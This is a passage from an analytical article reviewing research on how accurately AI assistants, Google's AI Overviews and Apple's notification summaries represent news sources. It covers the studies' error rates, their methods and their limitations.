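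Other errors were clearly hallucinations. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. In another answer, ChatGPT wrote that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the Swiss article it cited described the EU as reluctant to criticise the country.

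In the study, 15% of answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content as a source misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies. This less prominent figure is probably the study's nearest equivalent to a hallucination rate. It isn't an exact equivalent, because assistants sometimes named a broadcaster without linking to any article, which left nothing to compare the answer with.

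These rates also depend on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants struggled most with fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and disputed claims, all of which are common in news.

### Are the assistants getting better?

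BBC/EBU compared the BBC's 362 answers from the first round with 237 from the second. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with samples of this size.

The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger. But the second round's organisers had to choose the questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which made the test easier. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants may have to rely on other sources in everyday use.

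The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that the organisers were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the products tested had changed. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model even before the study came out.

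More recent tests give a better impression of chatbots, though the questions were different. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, and analysed the answers to 22 of them in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and some gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The questions covered subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, so the results are weak evidence about breaking news. Outdated information was a problem in both 2025 and 2026, and improving the model's writing can't fix it if the system retrieves an old page and fails to account for its date.

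NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines, using queries built around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did less well. A chatbot that makes mistakes can therefore still be better for readers than a search engine, at least when the danger is deliberate propaganda.

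### Working from a reporter's own documents

Choosing the sources for the model removes some of these problems but not all. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) imitated a reporter researching a story. They collected 300 documents about the legal battle over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. The five questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases.

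Each tool answered every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. One of the researchers then checked the answers sentence by sentence.

| Tool | Answers with a hallucination | Average number in those answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 |

The paper's results section reverses the table's counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but that conflicts with ChatGPT's document limit. The table's counts also give a total of 36 hallucinations, which fits the statement that the five most serious made up 14%. The rate for both tools is 40% either way.

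Hagar and colleagues recommend choosing tools that cite their sources, because NotebookLM did much better than the other two tools. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. If all three tools were equally reliable, NotebookLM would still do at least this well about 7% of the time by chance. The tools also differ in their models and in how they handle documents, so citations may not be why NotebookLM did better. Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional.

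The tools seldom invented people or numbers, although they fabricated a few quotations. More often, they stated interpretations more confidently than the documents justified. They did this mainly by describing a document's purpose or readership without evidence, such as calling an article "written for a general audience", or by dropping the attribution from an opinion, so that a senator's view of TikTok's dangers became a statement of fact.

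Under Ding and colleagues' rule on quotations, a summary of the Leeds story could drop "the company said", but a reporter would want the attribution restored, especially if the speaker is a party to a court case. Reporters can quickly check names and figures against a document, but an unsupported interpretation takes longer to check because they have to read enough to know that nobody made the claim.

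Some errors were more serious than missing attribution. In one answer, ChatGPT presented a TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that wasn't in the cited document.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews, the short answers Google places above its search results, reach more than two billion people, many of whom haven't chosen to use AI. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the largest test of whether the overviews' sources support them. Google returned an overview for 7,583 searches (13.7%), including 65% of searches worded as questions but only 7.5% of searches about politics.

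The language model Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, directly or in broader terms | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Not mentioned in any retrieved source | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS |
| Contradicted by a source | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the sources describe a flyby) |
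| Sources conflict with one another | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one source has 2023) |

About one claim in nine therefore lacked clear support. Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 from each of its five categories, and agreed with 98. In the other two, Grok had overstated the support for the overview's claims. Since most claims fall into the supported categories, even a small error rate there could hide many unsupported claims, and the 40 verdicts checked from those categories are too few to rule that out.

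The 7% could also be too high because Xu and colleagues left out pages on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and other social media, which they couldn't collect reliably. Those three sites supplied nearly 13% of the citations, so a video may have supported some of the claims in this group. The 2.7% that a source contradicts is the most reliable part of the result.

The 11% rate is a share of claims, while the broadcasters' 45% is a share of answers, so the two are not directly comparable. The average overview had 13 claims, about 1.4 of them unsupported. If errors occurred independently, nearly four in five overviews would have at least one. Errors probably cluster, as they did in Hagar and colleagues' test, which would lower that share.

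The figure also isn't comparable with a score for summarising a supplied article. An overview typically cites eight pages, and the test is lenient because a claim passes if any of them supports it, even if the link beside the claim is wrong. But the task is harder, because the model has to combine pages that may disagree or describe different years. The searches weren't all about news either. More than a third of the overviews answered searches about sport, and only 2% about politics.

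Better sources alone would not solve the problem. The cited sites were more credible on average than the others on the first page of results, but a source's quality had little to do with whether the overview represented it correctly.

In a second test, the AI start-up Oumi got a much worse result: the cited sources supported only 67% of the claims in 1,609 overviews. Oumi used SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Support is probably easier to find for answers to trending searches, which tend to concern events that many sites have just covered.

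Oumi also compared two generations of Google's model, in work for *The New York Times*. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the results:

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked sources didn't confirm | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and confirmed, as a share of all answers | 54% | 40% |

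The last row follows from the other two. The newer model was right more often, but a reader who followed the links could confirm fewer of its answers. In the terms used for summaries, factuality rose but faithfulness fell. Google replied that the study had "serious holes" and, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, that the benchmark itself contains errors. Wrong answers in the benchmark would distort the first row more than the second, because whether a page supports a claim doesn't depend on those answers.

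### Apple's one-line summaries

Apple's notification summaries compressed the news further than any of these systems, combining a phone's recent alerts into a line or two. Willison (2024) understood that the feature used a model with about three billion parameters running on the phone, far smaller than the models behind the main chatbots.

In December 2024 the feature's summary of a BBC alert falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The feature also reduced a *New York Times* headline about an international arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". This is the same mistake as "A man has been arrested" in the Leeds example. A short length limit makes it more likely because the words that distinguish a warrant from an arrest are the easiest to cut. SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature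 after series of false headlines* lists further cases. Summaries of BBC alerts claimed that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, and named a world darts champion before anyone had won the title. In January 2025, a summary of a *Washington Post* alert falsely reported that Pete Hegseth had been fired.

The summaries appeared under the publishers' names and logos, so readers had reason to think the BBC had written them. In BBC research cited in the 2025 study, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, which suggests why publishers are worried about this.

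The BBC complained to Apple in December. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Critics thought this inadequate, and later that month Apple switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps.

Apple brought back its news notification summaries later in 2025. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, users could choose whether to turn them on, and those who did saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." They could also report a bad summary. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* describes the feature's inclusion in the public release. The warning is accurate, but it leaves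 the checking to readers, and those who open every alert to verify its summary don't need the summary.

Apple next moved to pay for better sources. On 30 November 2026, it announced partnerships with news publishers whose reporting its assistant, Siri AI, will use in its answers. The first group includes the Associated Press, the BBC, CNN, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* reports that Siri AI is based on Google's Gemini models, and that Apple will pay publishers from a fixed pool according to how much it uses their work.

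Scire (2026), in *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, tried the assistant the same day. It answered questions about the news "reasonably well", but the links were poor. For the weekend's three top stories it gave no sources, and its only two links led to other subjects, one to a press release about supply chains. For the day's five top stories it linked to two pages, neither on a partner's own site. For news around Boston it linked to the home pages of three local outlets.

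This was one reporter asking three questions on launch day, so the links may improve. The deals give Apple access to good articles, but that is only the first step. Apple says answers include links to their sources, but a reader who gets no links, or the wrong ones, has no article to compare the answer with.

### Mistakes by publishers

Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that *The New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation, in words he had never used. Searching a transcript for the exact words would have exposed the error.

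Tobitt's article is a running list of journalism mistakes involving AI. Most of its examples are not about summaries but about other problems, such as articles by invented freelancers. Lists like this show what can go wrong but not how often, because they omit the summaries that were accurate.

The Apple case has the same gap, because the handful of known false summaries is compatible with very different error rates. Suppose a phone feature writes a million news summaries a day. If one in a thousand is false, that makes 1,000 false summaries a day, but only the few about famous people would reach the press. If one in a hundred thousand is false, that makes ten a day, and the press might report about as many as it would at the higher rate.

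### The missing human comparison

Human journalists make mistakes too, so an AI error rate is more informative when compared with a human one. BBC/EBU acknowledge that all news organisations occasionally make the kinds of errors they tested for, but they give no rate. Their 45% figure therefore can't show whether an assistant is worse than a hurried reporter, or by how much.

In the closest comparison with human writers, Zhang and colleagues found that freelancers and the best GPT-3 model did about equally well. Each summary drew on a single article, so the result covers only single-article summarization, the step at which models do best.

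In a fairer test, journalists would answer the same 30 questions under a time limit, and other journalists would rate their answers and the assistants' without knowing which were which. The human answers might do badly on sourcing, since ordinary news articles often don't link to their evidence. Comparing factual errors would be more useful. The test would also be time-consuming, as the journalists in the 2025 study reported that checking a single AI answer thoroughly could take several hours.

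Even if chatbots and news organisations made mistakes equally often, what happens after a mistake would differ. The BBC and EBU point out that news organisations have procedures for finding, admitting and correcting their mistakes. A newspaper can correct an article for everyone who opens it later, but a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may close the window and never learn that it was wrong.
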